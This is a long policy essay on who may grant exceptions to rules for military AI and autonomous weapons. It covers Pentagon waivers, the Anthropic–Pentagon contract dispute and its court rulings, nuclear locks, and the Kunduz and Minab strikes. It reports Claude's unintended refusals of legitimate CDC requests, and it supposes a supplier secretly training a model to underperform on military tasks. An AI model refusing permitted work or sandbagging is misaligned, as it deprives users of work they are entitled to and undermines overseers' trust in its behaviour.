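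The published plans do not give the new commander authority to waive Directive 3000.09 or loosen rules of engagement. Under the 2023 text, the commander could not request a waiver and would have to persuade one of the four officials to request it. An update could change this. If the command got the same standing as Special Operations Command and also ran attacks, one headquarters would build a weapon, test it, arrange its legal review and use it. Outside approval, which a waiver would remove, would then matter more.

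Congress has some leverage because a new unified combatant command needs a statute. The Pentagon planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command working by October 2027. But according to the November memo, if legislation does not come, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress also controls the start-up money, which is supposed to come from a budget bill whose passage is in doubt, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

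### Britain and China

The United Kingdom also keeps these decisions inside the executive, but it sorts projects by ethical risk. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI throughout defence, from office software to weapons. It requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risk go to more senior people for a decision. A separate 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Setting limits on a weapon before launch can satisfy this requirement.

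Sorting by risk avoids some arguments over labels. An American programme can avoid senior review by proving that its weapon is semi-autonomous, whereas a British one can still face scrutiny because it is dangerous. But the people who assess the risk may want the project to go ahead. British ministers have also declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, despite a House of Lords committee's request in 2023, so outsiders cannot easily tell when the ministry has made an exception. No statute requires ministers to notify Parliament of an exception. However, they sit in Parliament and have to answer questions there, while American defence secretaries answer lawmakers' questions in person only when a committee calls them.

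China has published its position mainly through diplomacy. In a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, work without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, an off switch is enough to make it acceptable, and the ban would cover only weapons that few armies would want.

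China has no public counterpart to the American waiver. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the armed forces, but China does not publish who approves autonomous weapons or who may waive that approval. Its clearest commitment came in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee later proposed putting a similar rule into law.

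### The case for leaving waivers to the executive

War can change faster than a legislature can act. If a new jamming technique disabled the battery's controls, a Deputy Secretary could approve a fix the next day. By contrast, the Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June, and six months later the bill was still not law. A definition written into a statute can also be hard to update when new technology soon makes it obsolete.

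This argument strongly supports letting an official grant a waiver, but it gives little support for letting the same official decide what counts as urgent, because Congress can write the conditions in advance. A notice sent after the decision would not delay it. Congress also passes a defence act every year, so it can correct a bad definition about as often as the Pentagon must now review its directive.

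Secrecy is a harder problem, because a waiver notice can reveal that a weapon exists and which tests it has not passed. An enemy who learned this would know where to look for weaknesses. But the defence committees already handle secrets of this kind. Federal law requires the Pentagon to tell them within 48 hours about certain sensitive military operations, including some lethal raids, and members receive those notices in classified form.

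Under the unity-of-command argument, the same line of people should make a decision and answer for the result. NSPM-11 takes this view, placing accountability for military AI in the chain of command and not with outside regulators (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). The president heads that chain, and voters can at least remove a president. If a committee shared the decision on the battery's unsupervised mode and the battery then killed a pilot, the Pentagon and Congress could blame each other.

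The chain of command runs up to the people who wanted the weapon, so it needs independent staff who can tell them that it is not ready. There are few such staff. Government auditors found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The administration's 2027 budget request also proposed cutting the test director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. That office is one of the few outside the military services that would still examine some weapons after a waiver.

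### The case for limits set by the legislature

A statute is harder for officials to change than a directive. A single memorandum put all of Directive 3000.09 up for revision in 90 days, whereas repealing an act requires the approval of both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or a supermajority to override a veto. Legislation also requires the consent of representatives of the soldiers and taxpayers concerned, including those who voted against the president. The US Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, so neither can plausibly claim sole authority over the subject.

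Defenders of executive control can reply that Congress has shown little interest in using the oversight powers it already has. Members receive notices after the fact, often lack technical staff, and may prefer not to share responsibility for a weapon that could fail. A committee controlled by the president's party may also ask few questions.

Congress cannot give itself a veto over each waiver. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president may veto. But Congress can make waivers expire by default. An act could allow the Deputy Secretary to waive review for 90 days, after which the weapon would have to pass the review or come out of service. The Pentagon would then need a new law to extend the exception, whereas without a time limit Congress would need one to end it.

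Such limits depend on definitions, which the executive applies first. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days. In 2011, the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past that point by arguing that the operation was not "hostilities". The Pentagon could avoid a 90-day limit on waivers in a similar way, because a weapon that it calls semi-autonomous needs no waiver. Congress could make that harder by requiring the Pentagon to report exemptions as well, with the reasons for each.

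## May the company that supplies an AI system limit how a military uses it?

A company that sells AI to the Pentagon can refuse to sell except on its own terms, and it can build some of those terms into the product. Unlike Congress, it cannot bind the Pentagon without the Pentagon's consent. In 2026, the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fought publicly over a company's power to set such terms.

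### Three ways to set a limit

A supplier can write a limit into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep the technical ability to change or cut off the system. These limits work very differently from one another once an operation has begun.

| Limit | Who applies it during an operation | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Military users, by keeping their promise | Nothing, if they break the promise | The supplier may never find out |
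| Trained refusal | The model | Requests it recognises as forbidden | The model may not know what the request is for |
| Technical control | The supplier | Any use, if the supplier can reach the system | It may cut off lawful uses too |

Suppose the invented air defence battery uses a language model to sort radar reports and recommend targets, under a contract that forbids letting the model fire without a person's approval. One night, with half the crew wounded, an officer connects the model's recommendations directly to the launchers. The contract cannot physically prevent this. Training the model to refuse such use probably wouldn't prevent it either, because the model's task is still to pick the most dangerous track, and nothing in its input shows that nobody will check the result. The supplier could stop the launches only by switching the model off during an attack.

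Of the three limits, only trained refusals can stop a use on a closed military network without anybody contacting the supplier. But they can also block uses that nobody meant to block. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no sign that anyone had intended this. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, but a gun crew in combat could not wait for a fix.

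The same order describes how little technical control Anthropic had over Claude Gov, its version for national security customers. Anthropic limited military use only by contract. It could not see what the Defense Department asked the model, and it could not access, alter or shut down a model in service. One safeguard scored the risk of each request, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a whole new model, which the department would test before using. The company could still refuse to supply that new model.

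### How the dispute began

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, the terms for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

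In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Six days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had based its proposals on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not mean to second-guess how the department ran its operations.

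The two sides met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which implies that Claude is a danger to national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which implies that Claude is essential.

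Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he accepted that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, but said some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do".

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

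The department wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

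The alleged approval role bears more directly on exception rules than the rest of the dispute does. Michael later said the allegation referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025. At that meeting, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, the company had offered an exception with an unworkable procedure, because an executive without access to the military's intelligence would have had to approve it while missiles were in the air.

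Refusing all exceptions would remove the phone call but leave an absolute ban. A waiver agreed in advance would be better. The contract could name the official who may suspend the limit, set a maximum period, and require the department to tell the company afterwards.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He did not identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

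### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had excluded it under two statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the exclusion under the older statute, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the exclusion under the other statute. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

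Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. She accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. It had also given the company no notice or chance to respond. The older statute covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks, not open disagreement about a contract.

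By then the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. It now argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future model, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that the department had broken its own regulation, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, had provided the assessment instead.

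On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", whether or not that person is an adversary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk.

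The judges had signalled their views at a hearing in May. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

Unpredictability is a questionable reason to single out one supplier, because every large AI model is unpredictable. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what could get them excluded. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's words pointed to a different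 kind of threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

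The petition was still pending in late November 2026, so the department could keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act, although Lin had ruled the other designation unlawful. No one still defends Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic in court, since the government conceded that no statute authorised it. The two courts disagreed about what the government may do to a supplier beyond buying from someone else, but neither decided that a supplier has a right to sell to the military on its own terms.

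The government has been less strict in practice than in its orders. In April, while the litigation continued, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic and published some of the terms. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

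The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract adds little to Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to the directive would not loosen it. OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic had, because its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI operates. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called this software "safety theater".

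The Information reported in April that Google's agreement allows the government to use its AI system for any lawful purpose. The agreement states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If a commander and Google disagreed about what oversight was appropriate, the commander's view would prevail. xAI also agreed to allow all lawful uses.

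OpenAI accepted weaker contract wording than Anthropic insisted on, but it kept a technical means of enforcement, which Anthropic did not have. A military worried about losing a system mid-operation should be more concerned about a cloud service that its supplier runs than about a contract clause.

### What the June memorandum requires

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, mainly addresses technical control. Section 2(c) tells agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. On the facts Lin accepted, Claude Gov already nearly met that standard. A cloud service that runs the supplier's own safety software would have more difficulty meeting it, unless the government approved each change to that software.

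The section says much less about the other two kinds of limit. If the supplier trained a refusal into the model before delivery and the government found it in testing, the supplier arguably has no power to prevent anything later. A contract term that only forbids a use does not physically prevent it, but a right to end the service if the customer breaks that term might. The demand for "all lawful uses" comes from Hegseth's January order, which a later Secretary could withdraw. The phrase does not appear in the White House text.

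Under section 3(b), companies lose contracts, including subcontracts, if they have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The memorandum does not define a pattern, so a company that refuses the same clause in three negotiations cannot tell whether its refusals count as repeated violations or as a single position.

The section then makes an exception to its own penalty, and it has all five parts of an exception rule:

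| Part | Section 3(b) |
|---|---|
| Rule displaced | The duty to end the contract |
| Trigger | The relationship is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security" |
| Who may grant it | The agency heads who must otherwise end the contract |
| Limits | A defined period of up to one year, with measures to reduce risk and closer oversight |
| Report | Written notice to two presidential advisers within 30 days |

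The listed reasons for a waiver include operational imperatives, testing and the sharing of threat intelligence. Agency heads may create a waiver process but need not. Nothing in the text prevents them from renewing a waiver each year, and Congress does not receive the notices. The memorandum creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a supplier that lost its contract while a rival got a waiver would have to sue under another law.

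The waiver reflects a weakness in the government's position. Nguyen and Horowitz observe that the government cannot build frontier models as well as the companies can, so it influences them through contracts and the threat of ending them. If only one supplier has a model good enough for an urgent task, ending its contract also hurts the military, and the agency head may have to grant a waiver to the company the memorandum was meant to discipline.

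### Should companies have any say over lawful force?

Amodei and the heads of other AI companies answer mainly to investors, not to voters or a chain of command, and they do not see the intelligence behind an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". He accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

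The problem is worse when a system has several suppliers, because their contracts can combine into a set of rules that no parliament or general would have chosen. Suppose one company's model finds targets, a second company's model ranks them and a third company's model plans the flight. If each contract bars a different use, a commander can use the whole system only for what all three companies allow, and may have to ask each company's lawyers what that is.

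But a limit that a buyer knows about before signing does not give the supplier a veto over military decisions. A helicopter's manufacturer sets a maximum load, and this does not put the manufacturer in command. A pilot can exceed the maximum in an emergency without asking the manufacturer, and a limit on an AI system would be dangerous if the military had to ask the supplier first. Hegseth's complaint would be fair against a company that insisted on being asked. It is much weaker against one that states its terms, cannot interfere afterwards and offers to help the customer switch to a competitor, as Amodei repeatedly did.

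The power a company gains by refusing also depends on who else is selling. OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to accept broader terms, so Anthropic's refusal deprived the Pentagon of only one good product. If all four had refused together, they would in effect have set US policy on autonomous weapons until somebody built a substitute. People who admire Anthropic's limits might not want the same power to go to a company that refused to let its model warn crews about civilians.

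### What "lawful" leaves open

In February, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, 2026). The department still maintained that its suppliers should rely on the law and on the officials who apply it, even though accepting Anthropic's two limits might seem to require no change in its plans if it had no interest in either use.

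Surveillance law leaves those officials a great deal to interpret. US agencies can buy some records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. Each purchase may be lawful, but AI can combine millions of records into a picture of almost everyone's life. Amodei told the department that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which does not cover such purchases if they are lawful. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

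The law on weapons is just as unsettled, since states still disagree about whether it requires human control. Parnell's "human involvement" could mean an officer who approves each target or one who marked an area on a map the day before. When a government both uses the system and is the main interpreter of the law, "all lawful uses" comes close to meaning all uses that its own lawyers have approved, often in secret.

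This argument supports clearer law better than it supports letting a company fill the gap. Anthropic's terms are vague too. "Lethal autonomous warfare" might or might not cover an air defence battery in automatic mode, which aims at missiles but can kill a pilot. If the company alone decides what the phrase means, it has the same advantage it objects to the government having. A contract could reduce the problem by listing examples of permitted and prohibited uses and naming a neutral arbitrator to settle disputes in the time between operations.

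### Is a limit on reliability different from a limit on values?

A company that says "this system is not accurate enough to choose targets" seems to be giving technical advice, while one that says "we do not want to help with this" is taking a moral position. The two can be told apart by whether the company would drop the limit if the system improved. If the limit is really about reliability, the company should be able to say in advance what result, in which test, would lead it to do so.

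By that test, Anthropic's limit on weapons is mostly about reliability, because Amodei tied it to what current models can do, and better models could remove the objection. Its limit on surveillance is mostly about values. The company did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which better engineering could fix. But a model that made no mistakes would be even more effective at mass surveillance, which is Anthropic's main worry. The company did not fully separate the two reasons, since it also told the court that dropping either limit would contradict its "deeply held values".

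Even a limit based on reliability involves a value judgment. As with the battery's certainty threshold, engineers can measure the errors, but how many to accept is a decision about the use of force. Suppose Anthropic's tests showed that a model picked the wrong target once in every 200 attempts. Anthropic may well be the best judge of that figure, at least under the conditions it tested, but the Pentagon knows more about jamming, enemy decoys and how its crews work. The Pentagon also has to compare the model with the alternative. If exhausted crews err once in 100 attempts, banning the model could lead to more deaths.

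A supplier's expertise gives it good grounds to publish error rates, warn against a use and refuse to certify the system for it. An official who wanted to go ahead could then sign a waiver and take responsibility for ignoring the warning. But expertise does not give a supplier such as Anthropic better judgment than an elected government about which risks are worth taking. The supplier may still decline to sell without a technical argument, because people need not help with what they think is wrong.

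Either kind of limit becomes dangerous when the buyer does not know about it. If a supplier secretly trained a model to perform badly on certain military tasks, the battery's crew might discover the limit during an attack. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting Anthropic of planning this, but the fear is the most legitimate part of the government's case and applies to every supplier. Disclosure and testing before deployment would catch most such limits, but could miss one that appears only in conditions the testers did not think to try. That is a reason to keep a second supplier's model ready, even when the first supplier has accepted every term.

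## How is the order of rules enforced, and who answers when an exception is misused?

Testing can expose a limit that a supplier has hidden in a model, and it is one of the few chances a military has to learn whether a weapon follows the military's own rules before lives depend on it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argue that an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully only if people can reliably foresee its effects, keep it operating within the law, and trace what it did back to a person. People mostly do the first before an operation, the second during it and the third afterwards.

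### Before use: legal review, testing and updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon they develop or buy would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol but requires similar reviews as a matter of policy. No international body checks the results, and states do not have to publish them.

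A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon has to review its exceptions too, because the weapon makes some of the targeting choices that a soldier would make with a rifle. For the hypothetical air defence battery, the lawyer has to examine the missile rule, the error rate behind it, and the default response to a track that looks like a missile but sends the friendly reply.

Reviewers may also disagree about whether the law requires human judgment or regulates only the effects of an attack, an alternative Boulanin and colleagues describe. Two allies could therefore agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

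Getting enough test results is hard. Suppose an army will allow automatic mode only if the battery fires on friendly aircraft less than once in 1,000 encounters. Even with no mistakes in testing, the testers need about 3,000 independent trials to be 95% confident that the battery meets the standard. (If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.) Simulations can supply the trials cheaply, but they cover only situations that somebody thought to simulate.

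A software update casts doubt on all of this evidence, because it came from tests of a different version. Directive 3000.09 requires new testing after changes to confirm that safety features still work. Engineers can enforce re-approval with a digital signature. The launcher runs only software that the approving office has signed, and changing even one threshold invalidates the signature.

If the enemy finds a new way to jam the radar, the crew may need a patch within hours, but 3,000 trials could take weeks. The army could let the crew load the patch at once but lock the battery in semi-automatic mode until the testers finish. A model that keeps learning in the field has no fixed version to sign, so the army would have to freeze it before each mission.

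### During use: second approvals, limits and nuclear locks

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of hardware enforcing precedence. In 1960, members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, now called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that the local crew does not hold, so a local commander can't use the weapon even if he or she sincerely believes that necessity justifies it. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

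US forces also forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, on switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The locks and the two-person rule enforce the chain of command, but they don't restrain the president, who can order a launch, wise or not, without anyone else's agreement.

American commanders worried that an attack on Washington would leave them with weapons they could not use. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the unlocking code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, a claim the Air Force denies. Britain accepted the risk of an unauthorized launch by letting its submarine crews fire without a code from London, because a surprise attack might kill everyone able to send one.

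Parts of this system would suit robotic weapons:

| Control | Possible use on a robotic weapon | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Planned strikes; switching on automatic mode | A mistake both people take from the same screen |
| Coded lock | Arming; adding new types of target | Whether a particular target is lawful |
| Area limit | Keeping a drone inside a chosen zone | Civilians inside the zone; false navigation signals |
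| Time limit | Ending a drone's authority to attack | Anything that changes before time runs out |

Time and area limits work best together. With only a 30-minute time limit, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can still end up 50 kilometres away. An area limit alone may fail if the enemy feeds the drone a false position, which is much easier than falsifying the time on its onboard clock.

The comparison with nuclear weapons does not hold for individual shots. A nuclear lock only has to check a code, whereas a robot's controls must respond to what its sensors detect. Nuclear crews may go a whole career without firing, and a locked warhead seldom endangers the people guarding it, but a locked air defence battery can get its crew killed within a minute. The army could therefore put a coded lock on the battery's unsupervised mode while leaving the crew free to fire in self-defence. Codes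 would also be harder to protect on thousands of cheap drones, some of which the enemy will recover.

### After use: investigation and responsibility

Armed forces usually investigate themselves. In the US Army's "15-6" inquiry, a commander appoints an officer to gather evidence, and the results can be the basis for discipline (Reuters, 2026). Consequences range from a reprimand, which can end a career, to a court martial.

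Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to control their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. If a battery's captain learns that its software has fired on two ambulances but leaves it in automatic mode, and it then fires on a third, prosecutors would do better to charge the captain directly for the third attack.

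State responsibility is broader, because a state answers for what its armed forces do, generally without proof that anyone intended the breach, and owes reparation for the harm. This holds whether a soldier or a soldier's machine picked the target. But victims can rarely enforce this responsibility, because courts in one country usually cannot hear claims over another state's military acts, and international courts need the state's consent.

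All of these routes depend on records made before anyone knew there would be an inquiry.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, loaded rules and the names of those who approved them | Who wrote the exception, and whether it was valid |
| Sensor data and the machine's classification, with its confidence | Whether the trigger appeared to be met |
| What the operator's screen showed, and for how long | What the operator could reasonably have known |
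| Each approval, override and dismissed warning, with a name and time | Whether a person decided or let the machine proceed |
| Messages between units | Who could have stopped the attack |

A log entry that reads "approved" is weak evidence of a human decision. If the approval came two seconds after the target appeared, the operator probably accepted the machine's choice without examining it. Drones usually destroy their records on impact, and jamming can stop them from transmitting any, so their owners need to keep a separate copy of the rules and limits loaded before launch. The Senate committee's draft defence bill proposed a repository of incidents, which would let investigators compare failures.

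### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

During the US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, people invoked a self-defence exception that did not apply. The strike involved no autonomous weapon. Investigators could reconstruct how the exception came to be invoked, partly from the aircraft's video and audio recordings.

The Taliban captured the city on 28 September 2015. On the night of 2 October, Afghan special forces planned to raid a Taliban-held government compound, and an American AC-130 gunship flew in to support the US troops working with them. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the aircraft took off 69 minutes early, without its usual briefing, and lost a critical communications system on the way. It then moved to avoid an anti-aircraft threat, which made its targeting less precise.

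The US ground commander could not see the compound and sent its coordinates through an air controller. The aircrew followed them to an empty field, then found a large compound about 300 metres away. It was the trauma centre of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders. The navigator asked whether this was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller said it was. When the navigator reported nine men there, the controller answered that the Taliban held the compound, "so those 9 PAX [people] are hostile".

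The crew had a good chance to catch the mistake. After the aircraft moved directly over the city, a crew member entered the coordinates again and found a different compound, which was the correct one. When the crew asked for a description, the controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. These also roughly fitted the hospital, so the crew returned to its first choice.

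The controller then asked the crew to "soften the target for partner forces", which is a reason to attack but not a claim of self-defence. A crew member worried that the instructions were vague. When the navigator asked which rule of engagement allowed the strike, the controller cited collective self-defence. The aircraft's commander approved, and the crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m.

The crew had checked that an exception existed, but not whether the conditions for using it were met. The ground commander had heard machine-gun fire in the area, according to Bangor Daily News (2016), but the Afghan troops were still more than five miles from their objective, and nobody at the hospital had shown hostile intent. The investigators found that the ground commander's instructions did not fit the self-defence rule. They called the attack "a disproportional response to a threat that did not exist", PBS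 reports. They also found that the ground commander "lacked the authority" to direct it, according to Military Times (2015).

Two people had to approve the strike, but the second approval added little protection because the ground commander relied on the crew to find the building, and the crew relied on the ground commander to know whether it was hostile. Even if fighters had been misusing the hospital and posed a real threat, the law would normally have required a warning before the attack.

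The MSF hospital in Kunduz had been on the US military's no-strike list since October 2014, and MSF had sent its location again during the fighting. But the crew of the aircraft that struck it did not have ready access to the list, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. Software that compared the building in the gunsight with the list would probably have raised an alarm once the aircraft was overhead. The military later began loading the list onto aircraft before take-off. This takes little effort and helps enforce the precedence of the no-strike rule, but it cannot protect a clinic that nobody has listed.

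The attack took far too long to stop. MSF staff began calling military and government contacts at 2:19, but the firing continued until 2:38. If the rate of fire was constant, about 130 of the 211 rounds came after the first call. The investigators counted 30 dead, and MSF later put the number at 42.

#### The penalties and MSF's criticism

CENTCOM (2016) reports that the inquiry identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Their penalties included removal from command, reprimands, counselling and retraining. The Intercept (2016) reports that none faced criminal charges. The US commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, concluded that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. But the military did not call this a war crime, saying the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

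MSF (2016) called the penalties out of proportion to the deaths and rejected the idea that a grave breach requires intent. The charity had asked for an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission and received no answer. It added that victims could not sue the US military and had no right to compensation, although US commanders made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families.

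MSF's legal objection is stronger than the military's short answer suggests. In 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that a reckless attack on civilians can count as a wilful one. Just Security points out that the Kunduz report never examined whether the errors amounted to recklessness. A court might have decided that the crew was not reckless, since they asked several questions and believed the answers, but it might have decided otherwise about someone who declared nine unseen men hostile.

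There is also good reason to question an inquiry controlled by the responsible command. The investigating generals came from outside Afghanistan, but Campbell appointed them and decided which of their findings stood. He approved their answers to his specific questions but rejected most of their general findings as unrelated to the strike's direct cause. Some of the wider problems concerned his own headquarters. US special forces had repeatedly asked their superiors how far they could go to help the Afghans and received no answer, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Report* (2016).

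Campbell kept a useful recommendation on withheld authority, which warned headquarters against "retaining the authority and delegating the risk to subordinate units". A general who reserves the power to approve strikes but cannot be reached in time leaves junior officers to choose between doing nothing and stretching the meaning of self-defence.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. US military investigators reached a preliminary finding within two weeks that the United States was responsible, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration still had not directly accepted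 blame or formally released its findings.

The targeting data for the Minab school strike were out of date. Officers are supposed to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data against newer imagery or data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.

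If those sources are right, someone made an exception to the duty to verify targets, and the software allowed it. A stricter system could have held back an old target until a named officer accepted responsibility for it. This would have slowed the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. But if a fresh check took an hour, 125 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The United States and Israel started the war, so they could have done much of this work beforehand.

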